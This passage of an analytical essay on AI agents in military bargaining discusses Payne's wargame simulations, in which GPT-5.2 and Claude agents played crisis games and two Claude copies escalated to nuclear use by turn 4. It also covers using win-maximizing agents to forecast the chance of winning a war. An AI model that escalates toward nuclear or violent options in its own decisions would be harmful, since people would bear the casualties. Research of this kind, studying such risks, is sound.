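The order therefore looks like a good gamble for A. But B has the same incentive to be rigid, and if both sides are rigid, they fight and together lose 0.20 of the prize's value. Nuclear powers could lose far more, so a tactic that makes sense in the limited campaign could be reckless in a nuclear crisis.

An agent willing to settle also need not be passive. If it maximizes its payoff over a long dispute, it can punish a land grab when doing so prevents further ones, and still accept a good offer. GPT-5.2 held back without getting anything in return, and Payne's rules gave it no way to reach a settlement.

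His score also counts only territory. When GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself, the game lasted the full 40 turns. One side slowly lost ground, but neither went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. Judged by what the two countries had left, this was probably the best result of the 21 games. In another game, a reputation for carrying out threats did not keep the peace. Two copies of Claude found each other highly credible, but their game turned nuclear on turn 4 and ended in a knockout on turn 7.

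Letting an adversary know the payoffs is also risky. Goldfarb and Lindsay warn that if AI becomes good at solving a problem, a clever adversary will change the problem. If B learned that A's agent gave great weight to A's own casualties, B might try to cause casualties rather than win battles. A would therefore like to keep its exact payoffs secret, but it also wants B to know that A will stop if B complies. Ideally for A, B would be sure that A will keep a deal but unsure how little A would accept.

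### Win-maximizing agents as forecasters

A more cautious approach is to keep the agents that maximize their chance of winning, but use them to estimate p, A's chance of winning the war. Every calculation about the bargaining range depends on p. People would still estimate the costs, judge what the prize was worth and decide whether to accept an offer. This fits Goldfarb and Lindsay's division between prediction and judgment, and nobody has to write the government's values into a program. The agents could also plan tactical contests that the government could safely separate from the rest of the war.

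The minimax guarantee makes such an estimate useful. If the simulator is accurate and the agent's strategy is close to minimax, the estimate is roughly A's minimum chance of winning with that strategy, whatever the enemy's goals.

Self-play training can guarantee side A a minimum chance of winning, but it doesn't limit A's losses. An opponent trained only to win has no reason to inflict losses that don't help it win, but a real enemy may want to hurt A as much as possible. Against a self-play opponent, A might have a 75% chance of winning and lose 5,000 soldiers. Against an enemy that tried mainly to kill soldiers, A might have an 85% chance of winning but lose 20,000. Designers would therefore also need to train opponents to inflict losses, so that A's leaders could see how high its losses might be.

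A simulator's estimate may also be precise but wrong. Go programs can play millions of games under the real rules, but Goldfarb and Lindsay note that data in war is often missing or unreliable. Programs that overestimated their own side's army could prevent a settlement even if people set all the payoffs.

Leaders could also draw the wrong conclusion from the number when it is right. Pressing on against the fearful B would be a serious mistake, even though a 95% chance of victory could seem like a good reason to do so.
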